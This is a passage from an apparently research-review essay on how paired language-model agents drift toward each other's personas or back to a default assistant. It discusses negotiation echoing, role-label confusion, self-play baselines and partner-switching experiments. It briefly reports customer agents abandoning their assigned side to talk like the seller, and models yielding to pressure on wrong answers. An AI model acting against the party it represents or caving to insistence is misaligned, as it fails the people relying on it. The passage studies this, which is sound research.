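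Traces of the original personas don't fully explain the remaining accuracy. In the solo stories, agents with higher openness scores used more words for positive emotions (a correlation of 0.68) and fewer for anger (−0.65). After agents had read a partner's story, these correlations reversed to −0.26 and 0.29, so the two groups had partly swapped styles on these words. Both groups moved in opposite directions, as partner-driven convergence predicts, and the creative agents moved further.

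It is less certain whether their personas changed. An agent that has just read a gloomy story may write another because it has picked up the subject. GPT-3.5 could also have taken the story for a sample answer or an earlier answer of its own, because the prompt introduced the partner's text with the words "Last response to question is" and gave no indication that someone else had written it.

The experiment was also small, with one model, now long superseded, and a single exchange in which one agent read the other's writing and got no reply. The model often mentioned its own personality traits in the stories although the prompt forbade it, which could have affected the word counts. The result is still useful because it shows that the questionnaire and the writing can lead to opposite conclusions about the same agents.

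### Customers who talk like sellers

Buyers and sellers are opposed by role as well as by personality. Shekkizhar and colleagues studied echoing, in which an agent takes on its partner's role, in more than 2,500 conversations. They tested 22 configurations of the customer agent, mostly models from 2024 and 2025 at different reasoning settings, against three sellers. Each agent had private instructions, such as a budget or a revenue target. A judge model, GPT-4o, checked every completed conversation for messages that suited the other side's role.

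Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed most, in 64–73% of conversations, even when its prompt stressed that it represented only the customer. Reasoning models echoed only slightly less than the others, averaging 32.8% compared with 37.7%. Human reviewers agreed with the judge model on 91% of 150 conversations. The rates depend on the judge, though. When four judge models read the same sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28% of conversations and GPT-4.1 in 46%.

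In all three kinds of negotiation, models playing customers echoed their partners more than models playing sellers did. Copying a partner should affect both roles similarly, so the imbalance suggests that the customers were falling back to the default assistant, which answers questions and offers options much as a hotel clerk does.

#### Copying or falling back

Some of the echoes look like copying. In one conversation, a hotel agent told the customer he was all set and confirmed the details, and the customer agent replied with nearly the same confirmation, including the customer's own name and a welcome to the hotel.

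In other echoes, an agent takes over its partner's role without having the partner's words to copy. A supplier's agent told a buyer, played by OpenAI's o3, that it had no details of the requested battery cells. The buyer replied with a formal sales proposal for 100,000 cells at $3.20 each, though the supplier had made no such offer. Some customer agents also appeared to take on the seller's role in their reasoning, where they referred to the seller as "the user" and treated the booking as a service they were providing.

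Comparisons between settings are mixed. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply-chain negotiations, where the buyer also represents a company and so starts closer to the roles that training favours. But echoing was generally much rarer between patients and doctors, even though a doctor's explanations resemble an assistant's. If agents were simply returning to their default persona, patients should slip about as often as customers. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the doctor's authority keeps the roles apart.

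In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the fallback inside a model, Qwen 3.5 9B. They had it reflect on real chatbot conversations twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. They then subtracted the average activations for the assistant's reflections from those for the user's to get a direction pointing from assistant to user. Most of 20 assistant-like traits, such as being cooperative, pointed the opposite way, although the relation was modest.

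In long simulations of users, activity along the user direction weakened, as expected if a model playing a user gradually becomes an assistant again. But these simulated users were talking to assistants, so convergence towards the partner would also weaken it. Jeong and colleagues show that the role has a measurable direction. Experiments still need to vary the partner to find out what moves a model along it.

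#### The pairing that would decide

A simpler possible cause of the imbalance between customers and sellers is that different sets of models played the two roles. Shekkizhar and colleagues tried 22 configurations as customers but only three as sellers, and they describe those three as low-echoing. A model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash could raise the customers' rate but not the sellers', because it was never tested as a seller. A fair comparison needs the same models in both roles.

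The experiment also needs a partner whose role does not resemble the default assistant. The simplest choice is a second customer. For example, two guests could discuss who should take the last room with a view, or two people could agree on how to share a hired car. Partner-driven convergence and intrinsic drift then predict different results.

| Pairing | If the model copies its partner | If it falls back on the default assistant |
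|---|---|---|
| Customer with a helpful seller | Talks like a seller | Talks like a seller |
| Customer with another customer | Takes on the other customer's needs and manner | Starts offering service |
| Seller with a customer | Talks like a customer | Remains a seller |
| Representatives of two companies | Begins to speak for the other company | Keeps its own side, in an assistant's tone |

Shekkizhar and colleagues recommend the last pairing for future work. Pairing two customers is more decisive because an agent that offers help can't be imitating its partner, provided the partner stays in role. The partner may also slip into offering help, which the agent could then copy, so the experimenter should script the partner's messages or test the partner throughout.

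The scoring has to change too. The hotel judge's instructions count phrases such as "Our hotel offers" as signs that a customer is echoing, but intrinsic drift could also produce them. When both agents play customers, the judge should score offers of service separately from the partner's demands, budget and turns of phrase. If a customer agent starts offering service to a customer who offers none, it is drifting intrinsically. If it insists on the other customer's late checkout as though it were its own request, it is either copying or has lost track of which customer it is.

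### Confusion over who is speaking

A model can lose track of its role because of how the experimenter presents the conversation. Chat models receive each turn labeled as the user's or the assistant's, and they are trained to write the assistant's next turn. Two models in conversation can't both be the assistant in one shared transcript, so if both receive the same labels, at least one of them receives its own turns labeled as the user's.

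The relabelling Luo and Laban introduced in SPASM removes this ambiguity. SPASM stores each message with its speaker's name and no chat label. Before an agent replies, SPASM turns this record into that agent's own view of the history, keeping the words and their order the same.

Luo and Laban compared this with the usual shared transcript, using three models in all nine pairings of client and adviser. Each pairing covered 50 client personas, with three conversations per persona. The models always produced the most probable next word, which removes most of the randomness. The table gives the range across the three advisers for each client model.

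| Client model | Echoing with shared transcript, by human count | By judge model | Echoing with own view, by human count | By judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57–82% | 52–76% | 0% | 6–24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12–41% | 4–32% | 0% | 7–22% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9–33% | 8–22% | 0% | 3–12.5% |

The judge model found a smaller fall than the human annotators did. It found a fall in eight of the nine pairings and a slight rise in the other, DeepSeek clients with a GPT-4o-mini adviser. Luo and Laban describe the human check on the relabelled conversations in two ways. In the main text, they say annotators read all of them. In a caption, they say annotators reviewed only those the judge had flagged, which would have left out any echo the judge missed. The large fall for GPT-4o-mini clients is convincing either way, but the exact figure of zero is less certain.

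Much of the apparent convergence in these conversations was therefore confusion about who was speaking. The sign-change test would not have detected this confusion, because a model that mistakes its partner's lines for its own will turn warm with a warm partner and cold with a cold one. Its movement changes sign and so counts as partner-driven. That classification would be correct, but the movement would come from a formatting fault that relabelling can fix.

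Role confusion does not fully explain how the personas change. One client, supposedly overwhelmed by financial planning, asked its adviser by its second message whether the adviser had thought about a budget. Later it told the adviser "You've got this" and offered to be there for it. The adviser's prompt forbade this sort of supportive talk and asked it to sound like a casual, slightly imperfect peer, so the client sounded more like a default assistant than like its partner's assigned persona. Luo and Laban propose drift toward default assistant behaviour as one of three causes, alongside ambiguous labels and a feedback loop between the agents. Relabelling could reduce all three by removing cues to continue as the assistant, so its success doesn't show which mattered most.

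The same fault also seems unlikely to explain the hotel and car negotiations. Shekkizhar and colleagues gave each agent its own version of the history, and each agent's own turns were apparently already labelled "assistant" throughout, since the printed code for an unsuccessful remedy uses that label to find the agent's latest message. The label may have caused trouble, though, because it identified the customer agent as the assistant and the hotel agent as its user. When the researchers required GPT and Claude Sonnet agents to declare their role with every message, echoing fell to about 9%. Declaring a role clarifies who is speaking, but it also repeats part of the prompt at every turn.

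Experimenters could separate these effects by running the same negotiation with three sets of speaker labels: "user" and "assistant", the same two labels swapped, and plain names such as "guest" and "hotel". In a separate copy of the conversation, they could also ask the agent which side had made a particular offer. If the agent answers correctly but still talks like the hotel, it has not confused the speakers. The pairing with a second customer can then show whether the agent is copying the hotel or returning to the default assistant persona.

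## Partners from other model families

When two copies of one model play opposed personas and the influence of their prompts fades, both return to the same default assistant, which looks like convergence. Models from different developers have different defaults, so they end up apart if each returns to its own. Pairing them therefore weakens a major rival explanation for growing similarity, that each model is drifting back to its default. This explanation is still possible because every developer trains for helpfulness and politeness, and the defaults have much in common. Researchers still have to estimate where each model would have gone without the other, and they usually take that estimate from self-play.

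### Why a copy can serve as a baseline

In the two-pull formula, a partner at p changes the model's position x by k(p − x) each turn. Two copies with the same prompt start from the same position, so p equals x and the partner's term is zero. Each copy then moves only towards a, the position where it would have settled without a partner.

In a self-play debate, the copies take opposite sides and each pulls the other toward its own position, but these pulls cancel when the two positions are averaged. If the copies are at x and y, one moves by k(y − x) because of its partner and the other by k(x − y), which add up to zero. The average m of the two positions changes by r(a − m), just as a single copy's position would. With r = k = 0.1 and a = 3, copies that start at 5 and −5 are 7 apart after one turn, while their average has moved from 0 to 0.3. A baseline that averages both sides of a self-play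 debate is therefore safer than one that uses only the supporter's replies. However, the pulls don't cancel if one side has better arguments and so pulls harder.

It also fails if the copies amplify each other. A copy that answers enthusiasm with slightly more enthusiasm is drawn to a point beyond its partner. If that point lies at (1 + g) times the partner's position, two identical copies settle at

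ra / (r − kg)

instead of at a. With r = k = 0.1, a = 3 and g = 0.5, they settle at 6, and with g = 1 they never settle. This distorts any comparison with a mixed pairing. If the same model talks to a partner that stays at 0, it ends at 1.5. Measured from the self-play endpoint, it has covered 75% of the distance to its partner, but measured from the 3 it would have reached alone, only 50%. A solo control would reveal the difference.

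### What copies of Claude talk about

Amplification of this kind could plausibly explain why some conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to gratitude and near-wordless symbols. Anthropic connected two copies, with little more than an invitation to do as they pleased, and described the results in the model's system card (2025), a report on its tests. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system reaches from many different starting points.

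When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, with the same philosophy and gratitude but usually without the later stages. A baseline taken at turn 30 may thus describe a state that the model seldom reaches when it is free to stop. In automated safety tests, which gave Opus 4 a task or a role, the model reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations. So the state doesn't require an unprompted copy as a partner, but it is much rarer without one. This is to be expected if copies amplify a tendency that each already has, although the tasks may also have made the state less likely.

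Ko and Geiping take the amplification explanation from Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025). That post compares the phenomenon to games of Chinese whispers with AI-generated images, which usually end in caricatures.

Later Claude models settle into different patterns in self-play. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic ran 200 self-play conversations of 30 turns with each of several models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The blissful ending occurred in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Opus 4.6 instead ended in exchanges of single emoji 57% of the time, and 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in a coherent but circular discussion of being unable to end the conversation. A self-play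 baseline from one release therefore can't be reused for the next. Anthropic leaves open whether such differences amount to personalities or to trained habits of style.

Conversations between models from other developers end in their own ways. When copies of GPT-5.2 talk freely with each other, they tend to design frameworks and procedures. One of their conversations about rock climbing ended with both copies repeating a slogan about climbing grades.

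Models from different families can also amplify each other. The forum post *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* includes a conversation between Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both began with the nature of consciousness and kept escalating in the same ornate language. In another informal pairing, Claude Sonnet and Grok invented a colour, wrote a covenant to honour it and ended up exchanging identical symbols. Such transcripts are suggestive, but without repeated runs and measured baselines they cannot show which model led, or whether either would have behaved differently with a copy of itself.

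### Debates between seven models

Ko and Geiping had two models debate for 20 turns on one of 20 topics, from zoos and school uniforms to the death penalty. They used system prompts to tell one model that it believed the case in favour and the other that it believed the case against. Self-play and mixed-pairing debates opened with the same neutral message. The models were small or mid-sized, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results may not carry over to the strongest models of late 2026.

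Six of the models were each paired with the other five, and GPT-4.1 nano was paired only with GPT-4o mini, which makes 16 pairs. The paper reports 17 because it lists Grok and Qwen twice, in opposite orders, with similar contractions (9.0% and 11.7%).

Contraction averaged 23.6% but varied widely between pairs, from 68.0% for the two GPT models to −1.3% for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, which ended slightly further apart. A different embedding model gave broadly the same ranking, with 70.4% and −13.4% for these two pairs.

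| Model | Average partnerward pull | 95% interval | Different partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | 0.586–0.742 | 1 |
| Nemotron | 0.588 | 0.554–0.623 | 5 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.540 | 0.491–0.586 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 | 0.484–0.551 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | 0.402–0.483 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 | 0.326–0.388 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.266 | 0.235–0.298 | 5 |

Claude Haiku moved least, and each of its partners moved further towards it than it moved towards them. Its dominance was 0.538 over Nemotron but only 0.042 over Qwen, and the Qwen figure could easily be chance. The off-axis shift averaged 0.82, only slightly above its average noise floor of 0.75.

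Ko and Geiping describe models with a large pull as malleable. But a live partner moves too, so the pull doesn't belong to one model alone. Let w_A be the partner's share of the total pull on A, as in the test with opposed personas, and w_B the same for B. Solving the two-pull formula for both models at once gives

α_A = w_A(1 − w_B) / (1 − w_A w_B)

A model with a share of w_A = 0.5 has a pull of α_A = 0.5 when its partner never moves, but only 0.17 when its partner has w_B = 0.8 and moves most of the way toward it. The share can be calculated from the two pulls as w_A = α_A/(1 − α_B). For GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, the reported averages imply pulls of 0.665 and 0.301, and so shares of roughly 0.95 and 0.90. On this reading, each model follows the other almost completely, and nano is hardly more malleable than its partner. Separating what each model contributes requires a joint analysis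 of all the pairs.

The pulls and the contraction also seem inconsistent. The two pulls in a pair add up to about 0.91 on average, so the models had closed about nine tenths of the gap along the line between their baselines, but the full distance between them had shrunk by less than a quarter. Some of the remaining distance may be real, since two debaters can adopt each other's manner and still make different points. Random variation between runs would also produce this discrepancy, because it moves each pull towards one half and the contraction towards zero. The true amount of convergence probably lies between the two figures.

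Ko and Geiping's data would allow a cleaner test, which they do not report. An analyst could check whether the change from Gemini's endpoint with Grok to its endpoint with Claude points in the direction from Grok's baseline to Claude's. This is the opposed-partner test, with partners that differ in model family instead of prompt. It does not use Gemini's self-play endpoint, so it avoids both the noise in that endpoint and any amplification between copies of Gemini.

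### Whether each model has a place of its own

A pull away from a self-play baseline means little unless self-play takes the model to a recognisable place. To show that it does, Ko and Geiping calculated a basin score, which is the average squared distance between a model's self-play endpoints and those of the nearest other model, divided by the model's own spread (the average squared distance of its endpoints from their centre). The score exceeded 1 for all eight models they tested in self-play, and they concluded that the models' endpoints occupy separate regions.

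The score exceeds 1 for any data. If the centres of two clusters are a distance G apart and their spreads are W_A and W_B, the average squared distance between their members is G² + W_A + W_B, so

basin score = 1 + (G² + W_B) / W_A

Two models with the same centre and the same spread would score 2, which is more than four of the eight models did.

The paper's appendix contains more informative numbers. A centre score measures distances from the model's centre instead of from its individual endpoints. This removes the automatic 1, but the score still depends on the rival's spread. An F-ratio divides the variance between the centres of all the models by the model's own spread. The appendix also lists the spreads, so readers can subtract the rival's to get G²/W_A, the squared gap between the centres divided by the model's own spread.

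| Model | Basin score | Centre score | F-ratio | Squared gap ÷ own spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 3.08 | 4.10 | 1.09 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 1.39 | 2.14 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 1.05 | 2.06 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.31 | 0.98 | 1.07 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
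| Claude Opus (10 turns only) | 1.84 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The centre score is below 1 for four models, and the F-ratio is below 1 for five. Only Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku have a squared gap larger than their own spread.

Two models' regions can be separate even when the gap between their centres is small compared with the total spread. The spread adds up variation over 384 dimensions, and the gap can still be large compared with the variation along one line. It is fairer to compare the gap with what chance would produce. With 20 topics per model, the centres of two models with identical habits would still differ by a squared distance of about (W_A + W_B)/20. The observed values are five to seventeen times as large, so the models have different average endpoints, though each lies within a wide region. For five of the eight models, replies on different topics were further apart at the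 end than at the first turn, so these models were not settling on a single point.

Ko and Geiping also conclude that the endpoints depend more on the model than on the topic. Their measurements can't support this, because they had already subtracted each topic's average from the embeddings, which removed any tendency of replies on the same topic to cluster together.

Ko and Geiping checked whether the debate roles had created the regions by running copies of the models as neutral "discussants" with no side to defend, and the models still diverged. They repeated only some of the self-play debates with new random seeds. They state that each baseline averages the supporter and the opposer, but not how many conversations it contains. If it contains only one, both replies come from the same conversation and share its side issues, so averaging them removes little of the noise.

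### Habits that pass between models

The stronger evidence for partner-driven convergence comes from the content of the replies. Ko and Geiping had a judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, score every reply for traits such as agreement and flattery. They compared each model's scores in a mixed pairing with its scores in self-play.

Across all the debates, agreement rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the last ones, and open rebuttals became less than half as common. The comparison with self-play is essential because without it, researchers would have counted this general shift toward agreement as convergence between the partners.

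| Model | Its own agreement score | Average change in its partners' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 0.877 | +0.167 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.812 | +0.060 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.696 | +0.039 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.622 | −0.109 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.363 | −0.076 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.194 | −0.278 |

Largely the same partners became more agreeable with Nemotron and less agreeable with Grok. Partner-driven convergence predicts this change of sign, and intrinsic drift does not. Across the six models, the correlation between the two columns is 0.92 for agreement and 0.97 for flattery. Six models is a small sample. Agreement also depends partly on circumstance, since a partner who keeps arguing gives a model less to agree with, though flattery is harder to explain that way.

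Claude Haiku's characteristic habit was commenting on the conversation itself. It scored 0.331 for this in self-play, and Qwen was next at 0.116. The scores of Haiku's partners rose by 0.15 on average. The habit seems to belong to the model, since half of the conversations between copies of Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's very different, open-ended setup were also mainly about the conversation itself.

It is less clear whether the partners adopted Claude's habit of commenting on the conversation. In a debate on banning phones in schools, Claude asked whether the two had tested their consensus or were just reinforcing it, and Gemini Flash Lite praised the question and joined in. Any polite reply to a remark about the conversation is also about the conversation, so Gemini may only have followed a change of subject. An experimenter could test this by forking the conversation and asking Gemini about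 something else.

When copies of the same model talked without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level of support for the proposal, with Grok's fairly high and Claude Haiku's below the midpoint. In mixed debates, the GPT, Gemini and Qwen models tended to soften whichever side they were on, some GPT debaters that began opposed to the proposal came to support it, and Grok continued to support it strongly. Softening could be a move towards the opponent or a return to a moderate default. The levels from the conversations without sides could help separate these explanations. A model returning to its default should stop near that level with every partner, while a model that follows its partner should end at different levels with Claude and with Grok.

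### Recognising the partner

Self-play and mixed pairings may also differ because a model could recognise a copy of itself and treat it differently from another model. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collected maths solutions, code, summaries and other texts from nine models in five families, and asked models to name the family behind each text. Many models identified more than 90% of the texts from their own family but struggled with the others, apart from moderate success with GPT. Accuracy was 33.8% on texts from models released before the identifying model's training data ended and 14.9% on texts from newer ones.

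The 90% is weaker evidence of recognition than it seems, because a model that always names its own family would get 100%. Choi and colleagues therefore also report the F1 score, which counts false attributions as well as misses. On maths, GPT models scored 0.37 for their own family. If all nine models supplied the same number of texts, the two GPT models wrote two ninths of them, and answering "GPT" every time would score 0.36. At least in this case, the models may have tended to answer "GPT" regardless of which model wrote the text.

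Models behave differently when they know who their partner is. When Choi and colleagues told a model which other model would use its explanation of a maths problem, weaker recipients solved up to 10% more problems than when the prompt mentioned only "another agent". Most models also won more comparisons when they knew which model was judging their answers. But the prompt named the partner in these experiments, so they do not show that a model works out its partner's family during a conversation and adapts to it.

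Ko and Geiping's prompts placed the models in an online forum with another "individual" and named no model, so recognition is probably a small factor in their results. It is still possible, because a model's messages can reveal what it is. For example, Claude Haiku often referred to being an AI, and some of its partners began to do the same.

To test for recognition, an experimenter can have a third model paraphrase each of the partner's messages before the other model reads it. The self-play baseline should pass through the same paraphraser, since that model has habits too. If the model's opinions still shift towards the partner's, recognition of the partner's style did not cause the shift. A smaller shift in style would be ambiguous, because paraphrasing also removes the style that the model might have copied. False names can resolve this ambiguity. If the prompt identifies the partner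 as Claude but the messages come unaltered from GPT, any extra shift towards Claude's habits must come from the name.

### Pairs that fall into a loop

Two models can also end up producing the same text because the conversation has broken down. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) ran 50 conversations between Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, with 25 turns for each model. Each conversation opened with a different sentence from sources such as novels, news and Wikipedia. The models fell into repetition in 35 of the 50. One of these conversations began with railway stations at night and ended in a long list of local places the speaker likes to visit, such as the library and the bank.

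Maiti and colleagues paired models from different developers, but the loops they found may not be evidence of convergence across families. They used pretrained models without instruction tuning, gave them no prompts and capped each reply at 50 tokens. Each model's input was the text the other had just produced, so a model given a short, repetitive passage had little else to continue. They also ran no comparison with two copies of the same model or with one model continuing its own text, so the loops may not require a partner from another family, or any partner at all. The exact share of conversations that looped matters little for current chatbots, which write longer replies and receive the full conversation history.

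However, chatbots do fall into repetitive loops, which distort the measures. Once two models repeat the same sentence, their positions coincide, so the contraction is 1 and the two pulls add up to 1, regardless of which model wrote the sentence first or what has happened to their personas. In Ko and Geiping's debates, the overlap in wording between consecutive turns rose to between 0.67 and 0.85 for the GPT models, Gemini and Nemotron, but only to about 0.2 for Grok and Claude. The four pairs within the repetitive group contracted by 43.5% on average, compared with 14.7% for the nine pairs that included Grok or Claude. In one debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite stopped arguing and thanked each other in near-identical phrases.

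Models that readily follow a partner may also be more prone to loops, so the repetition may not cause the contraction. But Ko and Geiping measured the endpoint from the final reply alone, which is the most likely to be affected by loops and farewells. The same is true in self-play, so if the baseline for Opus 4.6 at turn 30 is an exchange of single emoji, the distance to it shows little about the persona.

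Maiti and colleagues automatically flag a loop when the distance between consecutive outputs stays below a cut-off for three steps. An experimenter can use such a rule to find when loops begin, then measure every condition at the same earlier turn. Stopping each conversation at its own first repetition would be worse, because the pairs that loop soonest would have the least time to influence each other. If loops start too early for this, the experimenter can fork the conversation and ask each model a fresh question. If two models repeat the same farewell but answer the fresh question in their usual, different ways, they have converged on a phrase and their personas are intact.

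## Switching the partner in mid-dialogue and testing for reversion

Most experiments with opposed partners or partners from other model families keep the same two speakers together throughout a dialogue. Ko and Geiping, for example, never changed a model's partner during a debate. Such experiments can show that a partner shifts a persona, but not whether the shift lasts after that partner is replaced. Switching partners should bring the persona back toward its baseline if the first partner was causing the shift, but should have little effect if the drift was intrinsic.

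To separate partner-driven convergence from intrinsic drift, an experimenter replaces the partner partway through a conversation and checks whether the model moves back towards its own baseline (reversion). The residue is any shift from that baseline that remains after the switch.

### Several continuations of one conversation

The procedure is as follows.

1. Let the model talk with its first partner up to a turn fixed in advance, such as turn 10.
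2. Fork the conversation there, so that several copies share exactly the same first ten turns.
3. Continue one copy with the same partner and the others with an opposed partner, a neutral partner and a partner from another model family. Where the task allows it, add a copy in which the model carries on alone.
4. Keep the topic and the number of further turns the same in every copy.
5. Put the same test questions to each copy, on a further fork that the experimenter then discards.
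6. Repeat all this with many separately generated conversations, because copies of one conversation share its accidents.

In the two-pull example, the responsive model and the indifferent model are both at 5.80 after ten turns with a partner at 10. The table shows their values in later turns.

| Partner from turn 11 | Responsive, turn 15 | Responsive, endpoint | Indifferent, turn 15 | Indifferent, endpoint |
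|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same partner at 10 | 6.27 | 6.5 | 6.27 | 6.5 |
| Opposed partner at −10 | −0.45 | −3.5 | 6.27 | 6.5 |
| Neutral partner at 0 | 2.91 | 1.5 | 6.27 | 6.5 |
| No partner | 4.65 | 3 | 6.27 | 6.5 |

Five turns after the switch to the opposed partner, the responsive model has moved past its starting point to the other side, while the indifferent model has kept drifting in the same direction. With the neutral partner, the responsive model loses most of its displacement and settles at 1.5. This remaining displacement is its intrinsic drift, reduced somewhat by the pull of a partner at 0. The indifferent model's remaining displacement is the full 6.5.

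The responsive model moves back more slowly when it has no partner, because only the pull towards a remains. A slow return after the partner is removed is therefore not a sign of intrinsic drift.

#### Comparing the copies with each other

A copy's position can change after turn 10 for reasons unrelated to the partner, so comparing it only with its own position at turn 10 can be misleading. Suppose the new partner raises a new subject, which shifts the indifferent model's resting place a from 6.5 to 0. By turn 15 the model is at 1.90 and seems to have lost two thirds of its drift. A copy that kept the old partner but received the new subject would also be at 1.90, so comparing the two copies would correctly show no effect of the partner. This comparison also keeps regression to the mean from being mistaken for a partner effect, since conversations chosen for their unusually large drift at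 turn 10 tend to look less extreme later with any partner.

The gap between two copies n turns after the fork is

w(p₁ − p₂)(1 − (1 − r − k)ⁿ)

where p₁ and p₂ are the partners' positions and w = k/(r + k) is the partner's share of the total pull. The model's position at the fork drops out because both copies start from it. For the responsive model with partners at 10 and −10, the gap after five turns is 0.5 × 20 × 0.67 = 6.7. After a single turn the formula reduces to k(p₁ − p₂), which is 2 here, and dividing by the 20 points between the partners gives k = 0.1.

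Two opposed partners at the start of a conversation also reveal k, but only its initial value, while a switch measures it at any turn the experimenter chooses. This matters because Brockers and colleagues found that both pulls usually weaken within a few steps. If k had fallen to 0.02 by turn 10, the gap after one turn would be 0.4 instead of 2. The model would barely respond to its new partner, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that its drift had been intrinsic, when the first partner had caused it while k was still large. Switching at several turns guards against this mistake.

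#### Allowing time for the return

The best baseline for the copy with a neutral partner is a separate conversation of the same length that had the neutral partner from the start. In the formula both approach 1.5, so the first partner has no lasting effect. But at turn 15 the copy is at 2.91 and the baseline at 1.45. This gap of 1.46 shrinks to 0.48 by turn 20 and 0.05 by turn 30. Someone who tested only five turns after the switch would mistake an unfinished return for a lasting effect. Measuring at several later turns shows whether the gap is still closing.

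### Handing the conversation over

No published experiment appears to switch a language model's partner in mid-dialogue and measure the persona before and after. Some experiments replace the model, its instructions or its memory instead, and they suggest several precautions.

Because every partner's messages carry the label "user", a new partner looks like the old one behaving differently unless something marks the change. An announcement would do so, but it would also interrupt the conversation and might by itself bring back the default assistant. Two more copies of the conversation can separate the effect of the announcement from that of the new partner. In one, the experimenter announces a new partner but continues with the old one. In the other, a new partner takes over without an announcement.

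*The Handoff Tax* (2026) makes an unannounced switch on the model's side of the conversation. After a set number of turns, a second model takes over and receives everything visible so far, but not the first model's hidden reasoning. An experimenter who switches partners should treat hidden reasoning the same way in every copy of the conversation, since it could also carry a persona forward.

#### What the new partner should read

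The new partner needs context from the earlier conversation, but giving it the full transcript can make the switch less effective. If the old partner's messages appear in its context as its own, it may continue in the same manner.

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, observed this kind of inheritance in agents that shop, plan trips and search the web over several sessions. They replaced the model between sessions and kept the history. While shopping, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned budgets and verification more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. After inheriting the smaller model's history, it mentioned them almost as rarely as that model did. They score such shifts with the partnerward pull on a single scale, replacing the partner with the model that wrote the history, and leave out habits on which the two models hardly differ.

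Replacing the history with summaries or removing the reasoning from it reduced the number of habits that ended up closer to the source model's level than to the recipient's. A new partner should therefore start from a short, neutral summary. The copy that keeps the same partner should get a fresh instance of that partner, working from the same summary. Otherwise, the loss of the transcript could explain a difference between the copies.

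#### Reminders and order

Recovery after a switch is evidence about the partner only if the new partner's messages don't remind the model of its persona. A new friend who opens with "so you're the student with ADHD" has restated part of the system prompt. In the experiment by Leins and colleagues, the neutral friend never changed, yet a general two-sentence reminder reduced the rate of drift by 22–27%, and instructions about the particular symptoms that had faded reduced it by 87%. In *ContextEcho*, a reminder also restored assistant-like answers without a change of partner.

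The experimenter should also run the switch in both directions. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) had each of nine models finish conversations that each of the others had begun. A switch that lowered the score in one order could leave it unchanged or even raise it in the other. These were task scores, but a persona may likewise become warmer more easily than it becomes colder.

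### The old partner's words stay in the context

The two-pull formula ignores earlier messages, but an actual model keeps processing the old partner's messages. Suppose the responsive model is drawn towards the average of all the messages it has received, not just the latest one. After ten messages at 10 and ten at 0, that average is 5, and the model moves towards 4 instead of 1.5. After thirty messages at 0 in total, the average is still 2.5, and the model moves towards 2.75. This extra residue is not intrinsic, because it comes from the old partner's messages.

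*Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026) reports an aftereffect of this kind when the instructions changed instead of the partner. Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, received instructions to show one extreme of a personality trait and then, in mid-conversation, to show the opposite extreme. They mostly followed the new instruction, but less fully than in a fresh conversation. Models told to be low in openness averaged 2.30 on a questionnaire scale that starts at 1, compared with 1.00 in a single-round test. For agreeableness the scores were closer, at 2.33 and 2.00. The earlier personality probably interfered, although the longer context alone might also have weakened the effect of the new instruction.

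People revert only partly when their partner changes. In *From partners to populations* (2021), speakers described abstract shapes to a series of partners, and their descriptions got shorter as they got used to each one. With each new partner they went back to longer descriptions, but their opening description was a little shorter than it had been with the previous partner. They had apparently learned what people in general would understand, as well as what each individual would. After talking to a warm partner, a language model might similarly treat the setting as friendly and greet the next partner warmly. This residual warmth would be an effect of the first partner, even though the model was no longer matching any particular partner.

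An easy partial remedy is to add unrelated conversation before the final test. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) inserts eight unrelated questions and answers between an attempt to persuade an agent and the final check of its opinion. This tests whether a shift persists after the topic changes, but the model can still read the persuasive messages.

Deleting the history removes the old partner's words, but also everything else that distinguishes turn 10 from turn 0. The responsive and the indifferent model would both return to baseline by construction, so full deletion cannot separate the two causes of drift.

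### Wrong answers that survive a reset

The most thorough measurements of residue concern factual answers. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and the harder MMLU-Pro. That makes 14 pairs of model and test, with 500 questions per test. Scripted user messages argued for one particular wrong answer, tentatively at first and then insistently. After that, Shnaidman tried various ways of undoing the effect and measured

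gap = (probability of the wrong answer afterwards) − (its probability without any pressure)

This is a residue measured from the model's own baseline, question by question.

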